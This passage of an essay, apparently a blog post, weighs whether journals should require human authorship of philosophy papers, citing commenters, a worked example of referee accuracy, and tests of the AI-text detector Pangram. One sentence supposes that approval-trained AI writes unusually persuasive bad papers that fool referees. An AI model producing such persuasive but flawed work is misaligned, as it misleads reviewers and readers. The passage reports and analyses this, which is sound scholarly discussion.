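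A commenter on the post described losing this evidence. Before AI, they had assumed that a difficult passage would make sense after enough work, but with a difficult passage by Claude, they no longer knew whether the effort would be worthwhile. Kenny Easwaran reported a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to prove new results that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

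Dale Miller, another commenter, replied that authorship matters much less after publication. In Miller's view, it may help someone decide whether to read an unknown paper found online, but acceptance by a leading journal is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that authors have usually thought about the subject more than their referees have.

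Both could be partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30 per cent of human submissions and 10 per cent of AI submissions are good, and that referees accept 80 per cent of good papers and 10 per cent of bad ones. Then 77 per cent of the accepted human papers are good, and 47 per cent of the accepted AI papers. If referees accepted only 2 per cent of bad papers, those shares would rise to 94 and 82 per cent. Knowing that a paper was published can largely replace knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it, but only if referees are very accurate, and studies of how often referees agree suggest that they are not.

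Training on approval strengthens Schwitzgebel's case. If AI papers are unusually persuasive, so that referees accept 30 per cent of the bad ones, only 23 per cent of the accepted AI papers will be good. The argument would no longer hold if models came to write better philosophy than people do, because AI authorship would then be evidence in a paper's favour. In Daily Nous' discussion of refereeing, Graham Harman reports that papers he suspects of being written by AI usually have faults that would justify rejecting them whoever wrote them. This suggests that authorship may matter less for bad papers, but it doesn't help when the referee cannot see a paper's faults.

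Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording but objects to making human authorship a condition of publication. An editor can prove plagiarism by finding the source, but has no comparable way to prove that a person wrote a paper. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and referees' impressions. Alshanetsky fears that this would favour people whom editors already trust, or whose prose sounds human to a particular group, and so make peer review less anonymous. Jessie Ewesmont replies that journals could reject papers that clearly weren't written by a person and give authors the benefit of the doubt in the rest.

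Software may detect more than Alshanetsky expects. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* summarises several tests of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. In one, it wrongly flagged none of 306 abstracts from before language models existed. In another test, which was very small, it caught 39 of 40 papers written entirely by AI, and about 95 per cent of papers that mixed human and AI writing or had been altered to seem human. Authors may find new ways to evade it, and a journal would need larger tests before using it to reject papers.

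Even a perfect detector of AI text would not measure what Schwitzgebel cares about. It could flag a carefully argued paper that AI had only translated, and it would pass one that a person wrote without much thought.
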